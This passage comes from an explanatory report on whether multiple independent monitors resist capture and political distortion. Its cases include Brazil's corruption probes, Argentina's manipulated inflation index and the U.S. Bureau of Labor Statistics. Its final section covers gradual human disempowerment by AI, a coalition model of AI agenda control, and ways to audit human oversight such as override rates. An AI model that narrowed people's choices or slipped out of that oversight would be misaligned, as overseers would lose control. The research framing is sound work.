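Much of this was later reversed. In 2019 journalists published leaked messages in which Sergio Moro, the judge in charge of the main cases, advised the prosecutors. The Curitiba task force closed in February 2021. That year the Supreme Court annulled the convictions of former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, first because the Curitiba court lacked jurisdiction, and then because Moro was not impartial. In 2023 one Supreme Court justice threw out the evidence from Odebrecht's settlement with Brazilian prosecutors, which weakened many other cases. He later suspended fines that companies had agreed to pay.

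These events partly support the argument about punishment, because several bodies had uncovered the bribery but one court could still undo the results. Not every reversal should count as a victory for the companies, however. Moro was supposed to be a check on the prosecutors, and by advising them he removed one of the few protections their targets had. Brazil seems to have had too few routes to a lasting penalty and too little separation between its investigators and the trial judge.

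Brazil's experience is good evidence that overlap helped expose corruption that one captured institution might have hidden. It is weaker evidence that overlap reduced corruption, because better detection makes a country look more corrupt, and nobody knows how much corruption Brazil would have had with only one investigator.

### Influence that reaches every monitor at once

The bribe example assumed that a firm must pay each monitor separately. Most influence on regulators in rich countries is legal, and much of it doesn't require separate payments. In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, describes how industries gain an advantage. They are better organized than the public, can afford to challenge decisions in court, and have information that agencies need. They also contribute to the campaigns of the legislators who oversee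 agencies, and offer jobs that officials may want later.

A single effort can often influence several monitors. The prospect of one well-paid job at a bank may make a hundred examiners in three agencies a little more lenient, though the bank can hire only one of them. A donation to a committee's chair may affect every agency whose budget the committee controls. A second monitor adds little to the industry's cost of this kind of influence.

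The prospect of a future job does not always have a large effect. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that it made bank examiners lenient. But a congressional committee can use its power over budgets to put pressure on an agency. Barkow cites Arthur Levitt, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001 and wrote that members of Congress constantly threatened to cut its budget when it pursued aggressive rules.

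A shared outlook may be harder still to guard against, because nobody has to offer the officials anything. Officials who studied the same economics as the bankers they supervise, and who meet them every week, may sincerely come to believe that what is good for the banks is good for the country. Officials at five agencies can come to share this belief as easily as officials at one. In *Protecting the Public Interest*, Bagley (2010) told a Senate subcommittee that capture can look a lot like cooperation.

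An article on ProMarket, a website about business and politics, gives a more hopeful account of outside review. It notes that the president's economic advisers and budget office have often opposed agency proposals that favored the agency's own constituents. It also suggests that courts and auditors such as GAO may reduce this "cognitive capture". This seems plausible when reviewers have different training and don't need the industry's goodwill.

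Adding a reviewer can also give the industry another chance to win. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, reviews important rules proposed by most federal agencies. Some scholars have defended it as a check on captured agencies. Barkow, drawing on work by Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, replies that industries can lobby the office just as they lobby the agencies, and with less publicity. The office is also much better at stopping rules than at noticing when an agency has failed to propose a needed one. It can send letters urging an agency to act, but it sent only 14 between 2001 and 2006.

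An industry that wants to block a safety rule therefore needs to persuade only one of the two bodies, just as winning over the cheapest monitor was enough in the bottom row of the bribe table. A reviewer who could also force a reluctant agency to act would protect much better against this.

Small monitors may also be easier to influence. Suppose an industry would have to spend $9 million to win over one large agency, and the government divides that agency into three. If any one of them can expose a violation, the industry has to win over all three. The total is unchanged if each costs $3 million, but the industry saves a third if each costs $2 million. The cost could well fall this much, because a small agency may be unable to hire its own specialists or pay for a long lawsuit. It also has fewer senior positions, so its ambitious staff are more likely to look for jobs in the industry. Nobody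 seems to have measured how the cost of influence varies with an agency's size, so this is a serious possibility but not an established fact.

### One well-protected agency

These arguments suggest that a government might do better to spend its money and political capital on one strong agency. In American law, the usual ways to protect an agency are to give it several heads, whom the president can dismiss only for good reason, and to exempt it from review by the president's budget office. Barkow thinks these measures are often too weak against a well-organized industry, and cites the Consumer Product Safety Commission as evidence.

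She recommends paying more attention to where an agency's money comes from, who can run it, and where its officials may work afterwards. An agency with its own source of income doesn't have to please a committee every year, and officials who can't later join the industry have less reason to go easy on it. She also wants agencies to be able to publish information that wins public support. A legislature might provide all this for one important agency, but it is unlikely to do so for five. A single agency with these protections may well resist capture longer than five agencies with small annual budgets and no limits on later jobs.

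But independence doesn't always protect an agency from industry. Carrigan and Poole (2015) list stability, more lasting decisions and deeper expertise among its benefits, and capture among its possible costs. An agency that is far from elected politicians may spend most of its time with the companies it regulates. Relying on a single agency also means that opponents have only one agency to stop. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose design Barkow examined when Congress created it in 2010, gets its money from the central bank instead of the annual budget. A new administration still halted most of its work in 2025, though that pressure came from a government and not directly from an industry.

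Capture is also hard to notice when an agency is the only one in its field. If that agency says every bank is sound, critics can't easily tell whether it is right, mistaken or too friendly to the banks. State bank examiners looked lenient because federal examiners had rated the same banks more harshly. A second monitor can therefore help even if it doesn't prevent capture, because a growing gap between the two sets of findings gives outsiders a reason to ask why.

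Governments can combine a strong agency with additional monitors. Barkow herself lists an agency's relationships with other federal agencies and with the states among the features that can protect it. A government could put most of the money into one well-protected agency and pay a much smaller outside body to repeat a random sample of the agency's inspections, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The outside body would need its own funding and the right to publish its findings.

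Once an industry has captured an agency, reform is much harder, because the industry will oppose any change that would free the agency. Bagley (2010) makes this objection to Barkow's proposals in *Agency Hygiene* and suggests a separate body within the executive branch to investigate and document capture across the government. Procedures would encourage Congress to act on the body's recommendations, or the executive might even have to carry them out unless Congress formally objected. By Macey's reasoning, such a body would be fairly hard for any single industry to capture, because it would deal with agencies from every field. But every industry with a friendly regulator would have some reason to keep the body weak.

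## Are several monitors harder for a government to politicize than one?

A government can distort a monitor's findings in ways that no company can. It can appoint the monitor's head, cut the monitor's budget and prosecute rivals who publish different figures. Argentina's government did several of these things to its inflation monitors after 2007, while others continued to measure inflation themselves.

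### Argentina's inflation figures

Inflation in Argentina passed 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls did not bring it down. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC. The finance minister replaced the head of the consumer price office with one of her own former advisers, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*. INDEC staff went on strike in March over what their union called manipulation of the price index. By the end of the year the government had dismissed between 13 and 19 of them, depending on the source.

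Official inflation then stayed below 10 percent for years, while everyone else's estimates were at least twice as high.

| Period | Who made the rival estimate | Rival estimate | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Statisticians removed from INDEC | 22% | 8.5% |
| October 2007 to March 2011, yearly average | Alberto Cavallo, from online prices | 20.1% | 8.4% |
| Year to May 2011 | Members of Congress, averaging eight private analysts | 23.5% | Just under 10% |
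| 2011 | Private economists | 23% | 9.5% |

The removed statisticians had an obvious grievance, and MercoPress's *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008) treated their figure as an allegation. The government said the private estimates relied on small, unrepresentative samples. That was a fair criticism of some estimates, since a consultancy might follow only a small basket of goods.

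Cavallo, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a much larger sample. His software visited supermarket websites every day and recorded the price of everything on sale. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) combined these prices with INDEC's own weights for each category of goods and compared the result with the matching part of the official index. Between October 2007 and March 2011, online prices more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35 percent.

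To check whether the gap arose because supermarket websites are a bad guide to inflation, Cavallo made the same comparison in four other countries. The online indexes followed official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but not in Argentina, where the government had taken over the statistics office. Average yearly inflation in Chile was 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official data. In Venezuela, where inflation was higher than in Argentina, the figures were 27.4 and 29.4 percent.

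Cavallo also tested other innocent explanations. A second Argentine supermarket with richer customers gave a similar result. So did the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point, which ruled out that INDEC was just pricing controlled goods. He then recreated a basic food basket whose exact contents INDEC had published. By March 2011 the basket's price had risen 91 percent according to the online data and 31 percent according to the official data.

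The official series still rose and fell with the online one. Cavallo could reproduce it quite closely by taking a third of online inflation, so he suspected that someone was altering the totals at the end of the process instead of thousands of individual prices. A politicized statistic can therefore look realistic, and even get worse in bad months, while its level is badly wrong.

The false prices also distorted other figures. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated a poverty rate of 25.9 percent, compared with the official 9.9 percent. But the government seems to have used more realistic numbers for some decisions, since it raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012.

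### Fines, and an index from Congress

In February 2011 the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, gave more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines. INDEC reviewed the answers, according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*, so the agency whose figures were in doubt was judging its critics. Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies* reports that Moreno fined one well-known firm, Orlando Ferreres & Asociados, 500,000 pesos (about $122,000) that July. The firm estimated inflation at about 25 percent.

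Moreno's office said that the estimates lacked "scientific rigour" and could mislead the public. It based the fine on fair-trading rules about misleading advertising. Miguel Kiguel, an economist whose firm received the same fine, told the free-expression group Index on Censorship that those rules did not cover professional services and that his firm did not advertise.

Most of the economists the government threatened stopped publishing. Provincial governments had been calculating their own price indexes, but they depended on tax money from the central government, and Cavallo reports that seven of them announced they would stop too. These rivals had separate staff and data, but the same government could still put pressure on them.

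Two measures survived because that pressure could not easily reach them. Cavallo collected prices remotely and had published them on a website since March 2008. In 2011, opposition members of Congress, whom the constitution protects from prosecution for what they say in office, began publishing an average of the consultancies' estimates, so no firm had to put its name to a figure. Firms that identified themselves reportedly risked heavier fines or the closure of their offices, although the International Statistical Institute's *Update on the Situation with the Argentine CPI* calls the evidence for this anecdotal.

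The congressional index averaged the eight analysts' estimates and collected no prices of its own, so it added protection but no new evidence. If the analysts had all made the same mistake, the index would have repeated it. Cavallo's agreement with the analysts is much better evidence than their agreement with each other.

### What exposure achieved

Many Argentines already suspected that the official figures were false before the rival measures clearly exposed them. People notice what they pay for food, and expected inflation in surveys had reached 30 percent by the end of 2007, before Cavallo's website existed. The rival indexes gave Argentines a number they could defend and foreigners one they could use. In 2012, *The Economist* stopped printing INDEC's inflation figure and used one from PriceStats, a company that grew out of Cavallo's project.

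The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members must supply it with accurate data, also began consulting provincial and private estimates. On February 1, 2013, its board decided that Argentina had not done enough to fix its price and output statistics and issued a declaration of censure, which Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* reproduces. The IMF had never before censured a member over its data.

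None of this corrected the official index. The government introduced a new one in early 2014, and at first it was much closer to the private estimates, which suggests that outside pressure had some effect. But official inflation for 2014 was about 24 percent, while the congressional index showed more than 38 percent. Argentina's courts were little help either, and Beker and a coauthor complained of their silence in a 2012 conference paper.

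Real correction came only after Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. He put INDEC under Jorge Todesca, whose consultancy had been fined for its inflation estimates. INDEC suspended its price index while rebuilding it, and referred users to the indexes of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, INDEC's recovery helped Argentina with foreign investors and the IMF, even though the agency consistently reported grim news.

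Argentina's rival monitors therefore exposed the manipulation of the official figure and, at the end, temporarily replaced it. They could not control what the government published, and the official figure still determined payments on inflation-linked bonds. Exposure may have contributed to the censure and the election result, but there is no way to separate its effect from everything else voters disliked about a government after twelve years in power.

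### The Bureau of Labor Statistics after August 2025

On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes American employment and inflation figures. Earlier that day, the BLS had reported weak job growth for July and sharply cut its estimates for the previous two months. Trump called the numbers "rigged", as the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* recounts. He offered no evidence. Large revisions are normal when late survey responses change an early estimate.

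Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) found no evidence of manipulation in the intervening year. Hours before the vote, the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

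The bureau has continued to publish unwelcome figures. On December 4, 2026, it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and it lowered its job figures for the two previous months by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a modest, steady distortion. Argentina's official inflation also rose when real inflation did. Ruling out such a distortion requires comparing the level of the figures with a separate measure.

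### Who can check the American job figures?

Several companies publish their own job numbers. ADP, which processes payrolls, has records for about 26 million workers, roughly a fifth of private employment. Revelio Labs counts people using their online professional profiles, and released its series publicly in response to events at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. LinkUp counts job postings on employers' websites. *Monthly Job Reports*, by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, compared all three with the bureau's monthly job changes from 2022 to 2025.

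| Series | Correlation with BLS | Months in which it got the direction right |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 0.80 | 90% |
| Revelio | 0.69 | 90% |
| LinkUp | 0.53 | 94% |

The last column is weak evidence of ADP's accuracy because employment grew in most of those months, so a series that showed growth every month would also have scored well. ADP came within 25 percent of the official change in fewer than half of the months. In April 2020, when the pandemic began, ADP showed a loss of 6.1 million jobs, while the BLS reported a loss of 19.6 million.

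These differences would hide a modest distortion. Suppose the monthly gap between ADP and the BLS varies by chance with a standard deviation of 60,000 jobs, and a government adds 30,000 false jobs every month. After a year, the average gap would be 30,000, with a standard error of about 17,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one year out of twelve, so a critic would have very little proof of manipulation. Argentina's distortion was far easier to see because official inflation fell short of online inflation by an average of 0.84 percentage points a month.

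The private series also depend on the bureau. Once a year, ADP adjusts its total to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which the BLS compiles and also uses to correct its own monthly survey. If someone falsified that census, the false jobs would enter ADP's series at the next adjustment, and the gap between it and the official series would close. The best protection is that the census is built from unemployment insurance records held by fifty state governments. A false national total would not match those records, but someone would have to add them up to find the discrepancy.

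Regional central banks publish estimates too. The Chicago Fed forecasts the unemployment rate from unemployment insurance claims, Google searches and other current data. But it weights these inputs by fitting them to the official household survey, which produces the unemployment rate it is forecasting. Its forecast might reveal a sudden break in the official rate, but a slow distortion would gradually become part of the model.

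The 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 tested these substitutes. The BLS published no unemployment rate for October, the first time it had missed a month. ADP had reported a loss of 32,000 jobs for September and Revelio a gain of 60,000, and no official figure was available then to help decide between them. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* adds that companies struggle to measure unemployment at all, because people who have given up looking for work don't appear on payrolls or job sites. Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor appointed by Trump, said at the time that none of the private series were "sufficient replacements", according to Quartz.

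So far, the bureau has suffered more visibly from a lack of staff and money than from false numbers. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau has reduced the sample of prices behind the inflation index and stopped calculating about 350 producer price indexes. Years of thin budgets under both parties contributed to this, and the cuts are not evidence of an intent to mislead. But a weakened bureau makes honest mistakes more often, and outsiders have trouble telling these from deliberate distortions.

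The Census Bureau, which conducts the household survey for the BLS, is under clearer political pressure. WVIA's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the bureau's parent department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. A month earlier, the bureau had given political appointees leading roles on a data committee that career staff used to run, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee*. Both agencies answer to the same president, so having two offers little protection if he wants to change what they both report.

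### Reputation or legal protection?

One response is to protect the official agency better, for example by giving its head a fixed term or placing it outside the president's control. In *Institutional Design versus Reputational Effects on Bureaucratic Performance* (2005), George Krause and James Douglas tested whether such protections matter by comparing economic and budget forecasts from American agencies with different degrees of political insulation. The agencies included the president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office, which serves both parties in Congress.

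Krause and Douglas found no systematic difference in forecast quality between the agencies closest to the president and more insulated ones, which suggests that insulation was not decisive. They argued that every agency wanted to keep a reputation for competence, and that this mattered more than its legal structure.

This is encouraging for agencies whose work is easy to check. A budget forecast can be compared with the actual deficit within a year or two, and a forecaster who is always too optimistic soon loses credibility. Inflation figures can't be checked this way, because the official index is itself the usual record of what happened. The comparison also can't show how a lone agency would behave. The president's budget office knew that Congress's forecasters would publish their own figures, which may have helped keep it honest.

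The Wilson Center describes INDEC before 2007 as one of the best statistics agencies in the region. That reputation gave its statisticians a reason to refuse to change the index, and some apparently did refuse, but it did not stop the government from replacing them.

### The case for a single figure

Some countries deliberately rely on one trusted statistics office. Inflation-linked pensions, bonds and wage agreements need a single official inflation figure, and having two would lead to many lawsuits. A single figure can also be harder to dispute. If five agencies publish five unemployment rates, a minister can quote the lowest and tell reporters that the experts disagree.

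How much a minister gains by choosing the most convenient figure depends on why the figures differ. Suppose unemployment is really 5 percent, and five honest agencies each estimate it independently with a standard error of 0.2 points. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 4.8 percent. Quoting it is misleading, but it understates unemployment by only about 0.2 points on average.

A politicized agency can be wrong by any amount. Suppose one reports inflation at 8 percent. If it is the only monitor, no one has another figure to compare with that. If four honest monitors also report 18, 19, 21 and 22 percent, a minister can still quote 8, but the median of the five is 19, and anyone who sees the whole list will notice that 8 is far below the rest.

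During the shutdown, ADP and Revelio disagreed about whether the country was gaining jobs, and without the official survey their disagreement could not be settled. The need for such a reference point is the stronger part of the argument for a single authority. A government can keep one by giving a single figure legal force, so that contracts can rely on it. It can still let rivals publish their own figures, which critics can use to check the official one.

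### Thermometers and skeptics

Several groups calculate the average temperature of the Earth's surface, which makes them a good test of whether rival figures weaken public confidence in a finding. In the United States, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) each publish a series. The British weather service produces one with the University of East Anglia, and Japan's weather agency has its own.

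In November 2009 someone published emails taken from the East Anglia group, and critics accused its scientists of manipulating data. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who doubted the existing temperature records, started a new one, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2011 his team reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9 degrees Celsius since the 1950s, very close to the earlier results. The team had strong reason to look for serious mistakes in the existing records but found none, which persuaded Muller that those records were reliable.

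The groups' agreement is less independent than their number suggests, because they use many of the same weather stations. It is good evidence that nobody distorted the calculations, but weaker evidence that the thermometer readings were accurate. Researchers tested the measurements more directly during a later dispute. In 2015 NOAA revised its ocean record and found more warming in recent years than its previous version had shown. The chairman of the House science committee accused the agency of altering data for political reasons and subpoenaed its scientists' emails. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues then built separate records from buoys, satellites and robotic floats, which did not need the disputed adjustments. Their results, published in 2017, matched NOAA's new figures.

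Disagreement between monitors also helped scientists find errors. In the 1990s a satellite record from the University of Alabama in Huntsville showed much less warming of the lower atmosphere than scientists would expect from the surface records. Another group examined the satellite data and found that the Alabama scientists had not allowed for the satellites' gradual loss of altitude. In 2005 the same group found another error, in the correction for the time of day, which the Alabama scientists accepted. For some years politicians could quote the record that suited them, but the scientists could trace the differences because each group could examine the measurements the other used.

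### Team B

In 1976 a rival intelligence assessment was itself a political instrument. Critics of détente, the policy meant to reduce tension with the Soviet Union, believed that the CIA was underestimating Soviet military power. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers asked for a competing analysis in 1975, but the CIA's director refused. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

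The outsiders became known as Team B. Two of their panels studied the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defense, and caused little controversy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions. Its organizers chose members whose view of those intentions was already more pessimistic than the CIA's, and did not set up another panel of people whose view was less pessimistic than the CIA's. The Pipes panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and was prepared to fight a nuclear war. The press reported its findings before Jimmy Carter took office, and opponents of arms control used them for years.

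Several of the panel's claims were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as the country actually had. When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that one might exist anyway, which no evidence could have counted against.

Pipes had a reasonable case for a second opinion, because the CIA had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in some earlier years. But the agency's later review found that it had mostly overestimated Soviet modernization between 1974 and 1986, and Team B pushed it toward even higher estimates. The Energy Department's dissent on Iraq's aluminum tubes came from specialists whose jobs existed before the dispute, whereas people who wanted Team B's conclusion had helped choose who would write it.

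Team B also had no new data. It interpreted the CIA's secret files differently, and the public could see neither the files nor the reasoning. When the two assessments disagreed, outsiders could only choose which group to believe.

### When rival measures protect

Separate raw data matter most, because they let a rival find something the official agency has hidden. Sharing other parts of the work does less harm. Cavallo used INDEC's weights so that the government could not blame the gap on a different basket of goods. ADP's annual adjustment is more dangerous because it brings official totals into the result.

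A government can't silence every monitor with one decision if they are appointed and funded separately. Monitors whose heads all depend on one president for their jobs can all fail for the same reason, even if their methods differ. Separate appointments are not enough if the monitors share a source of funding, as the Argentine provinces discovered. Companies and foreign universities are harder for a government to control, although a company can stop publishing a data series when it is no longer profitable.

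When monitors publish their methods, outsiders can find out why two figures differ, and a false accusation is harder to sustain because anyone can repeat the calculation. A hostile government can easily criticize a consultancy that keeps its formula secret for commercial reasons. ADP has this weakness because, according to the Richmond Fed's comparison, it does not fully explain how it weights its sample.

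A rival measure is also more useful if it exists before a government interferes with the official one. Cavallo began collecting prices nine months after the takeover of INDEC, so he had no earlier Argentine record to compare and had to rely on the match between his data and official figures in four other countries. The American job series have already been compared with BLS figures for years, so a lasting new gap would be noticeable, provided their owners keep a version that they don't adjust to the official totals.

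## Who measures human influence over AI-run systems today, and where do they overlap?

Cavallo could show how false Argentina's inflation figures were because economists broadly agree on how to measure inflation. Nobody has agreed on how to measure the influence people keep over an economy or government that relies on AI. Several bodies publish relevant figures, but most collect them for other reasons.

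### What gradual disempowerment means

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of votes and consumer choice, but also because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so neither can ignore people for long. If AI did most of this work, firms and governments would have less reason to care what people want.

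People could lose influence over companies and governments without any AI system seizing power. A company replaces some of its staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets software draft its rules because the software is faster. Each step may be sensible, but Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of influence could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction. They also argue that losing influence over one system would weaken people's influence over the others.

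Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many countries they keep their votes, their savings and generous benefits. This suggests that people might keep control through law and ownership even if nobody needed their labor. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, however, pensioners are safe partly because their states still depend on most of their citizens. That dependence has not yet ended in any country, so we don't know what would happen if it did.

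The paper proposes measures for each system. For the economy, analysts could track the share of output that comes from AI, separately from labor and ordinary capital. For culture, they could track how much widely read and watched material comes from AI, and how much people rely on AI in dealing with each other. The political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and propaganda, and the complexity of legislation. Complexity matters because legislators who can't follow a law without AI have to trust the AI's interpretation of it.

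Some of these figures would be hard to calculate. If an accountant does half of her work with software, her firm's accounts don't show how much of the fee to credit to the software.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research institute RAND, tries to define lost influence more exactly using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question together, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The paper's three measures are which coalitions are decisive, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

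In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | All human | No humans | Average humans in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
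| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the AIs can decide without any human, while the humans need at least one AI to decide anything. The smallest coalition that can decide has three members in every row, so an analyst who tracked only its size would miss this change. Tracking size would reveal a different kind of loss. If the committee dropped two of its five humans without replacing them, two people could decide instead of three.

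Moon and Boudreaux also describe agenda control, a loss of human influence that leaves the membership unchanged. Suppose five humans choose whom to hire, but an AI first cuts 200 applicants to three. The committee still matches the top row of the table, even though the AI alone has rejected 197 people. To detect this, an analyst has to examine how the options reached the committee as well as who voted.

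The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. In the simple version here, a committee of five humans that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, the whole committee. Whether the number of coalitions is alarming therefore depends on who belongs to them.

Nobody yet collects figures on human influence over AI-run systems across a whole economy. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions. He also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles.

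### Heavy use can leave people in charge

Most existing figures measure how much people use AI, but heavy use does not by itself show that anyone has lost influence. A programmer who has AI write all her code may still choose what to build and build things she couldn't have built before. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways because he can now write apps and simulations.

Override rates measure human influence more directly, but they are ambiguous too. Suppose an AI's advice is wrong in 10 percent of cases and officials override it in 8 percent, always correctly. If the override rate later falls to 1.6 percent, the AI may have improved so that it is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, with officials still catching 80 percent of its errors. Or the AI may be no better, and officials may have mostly stopped reading its advice and now catch only 16 percent of its errors. A supervisor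 could tell which has happened by inserting some recommendations known to be wrong and checking whether officials override them.

Figures on AI use are still worth having, because people can't hand decisions to AI without using it. They are best treated as a guide to where to look more closely.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau runs the largest survey. It divides 1.2 million businesses into groups and sends questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages six rounds up to early October 2026. In that average, 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with between 21 and 34 percent in the smaller size classes.

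Other surveys give much higher figures. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 66 percent of small businesses used AI. Goldman Sachs found 86 percent in August, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but surveyed only people who had been through its own training program for small businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69 percent of firms used AI.

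Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms use AI, another survey found that 41 percent of workers use generative AI at work, and the Atlanta Fed found that 78 percent of the labor force is employed at firms that have adopted AI (TechInformed). If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, only 10 percent of firms use AI, but they employ 91 percent of the workers.

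Weighting by employees probably can't explain the whole gap. Even in the Census Bureau's largest size class, only about two firms in five reported using AI almost a year later. For weighting to explain the whole gap, the very largest firms would have to be much heavier users than the rest of that class. The surveys also word their questions differently and ask different people. An executive may not know what her staff do, or may say yes because using AI sounds modern.

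Trends are easier to compare across surveys than levels. In September 2025, an investment firm published a chart of Census data that seemed to show large companies cutting back on AI. But AI use in the survey of workers grew fastest in the quarter to November, and the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) later put it at about 43 percent. The Census figure for large firms also rose, from around 30 percent in February 2026 to around 40 percent in October. The apparent decline was either brief or limited to one survey, and the worker survey gave readers a reason to doubt it at the time.

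The wording of the Census series has also changed twice. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It then asked about any business function, so the earlier answers cannot be compared with the later ones.

In October 2026, following an order by President Trump, the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" and added a note about the old name. In the next results, the share of firms that did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share that said yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, but among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent.

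The new name may not have caused the confusion, but even a harmless change of wording can make a trend hard to read. Trump's order doesn't apply to private surveys, so they can help show whether AI use has really changed. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) describes a household survey in which the Census Bureau also asks workers directly. That is a useful second method, but the order covers the bureau's other surveys too.

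None of these surveys shows how much firms depend on AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80 percent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but that in only 40 percent do at least half use it. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

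Employment is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concern, since people whose work nobody needs have less bargaining power. Entry-level jobs are a natural place to look for early losses, because it is easier for firms to stop hiring than to dismiss people.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford study this with records from the payroll company ADP. They compare young workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with young workers in less exposed ones. In the August 2026 update of their study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. In the first version, a year earlier, the relative decline was 13 percent. The researchers found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

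Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, used the government's monthly household survey instead. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), they found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, who are more likely than others to be graduates. But they found tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into those occupations.

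Both results can be true. The Stanford researchers count people in jobs, while unemployment figures count jobless people who are looking for work. Suppose that out of 1,000 young graduates who are working or looking for work, 60 are unemployed and 300 would normally have exposed jobs. If the number of such jobs falls by 19 percent, 57 fewer people have one. Perhaps 40 of them take other work, 10 go back to university, and 7 become unemployed. Unemployment then rises from 6.0 to 6.8 percent. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the rate has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, so the change could easily be undetectable in a single month's survey.

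The two sources also leave out different people. ADP has no record of a graduate who has never worked for one of its clients. The household survey can include her, but it classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, so someone who has never had a job doesn't count as exposed to AI. The survey's measure of unemployment among exposed workers therefore misses some of the people a hiring slowdown would hurt most.

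Firms' own accounts don't settle the question. Jarmin reports in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* that nearly all firms using AI in 2024 told the Census Bureau that it had not changed their employment, but a firm can truthfully say this while hiring fewer beginners and keeping more of its older staff.

Better data could largely settle the dispute. The Census Bureau holds state unemployment insurance records that track most workers' earnings from one employer to the next. Researchers could link these to firms' answers about AI and compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that had not. If both groups cut hiring of young people equally, high interest rates or earlier overhiring would be a more likely cause than AI. If the adopters cut back much more, researchers could also use the records to see whether the people those firms would once have hired found other jobs, and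 at what pay.

The earnings records generally don't list occupations, so researchers would need to add them from another survey. Firms that adopt AI may also differ in ways the records don't capture. Even so, this would be much more informative than continuing to compare a payroll total with an unemployment rate.

### How much of their own work do AI developers hand over?

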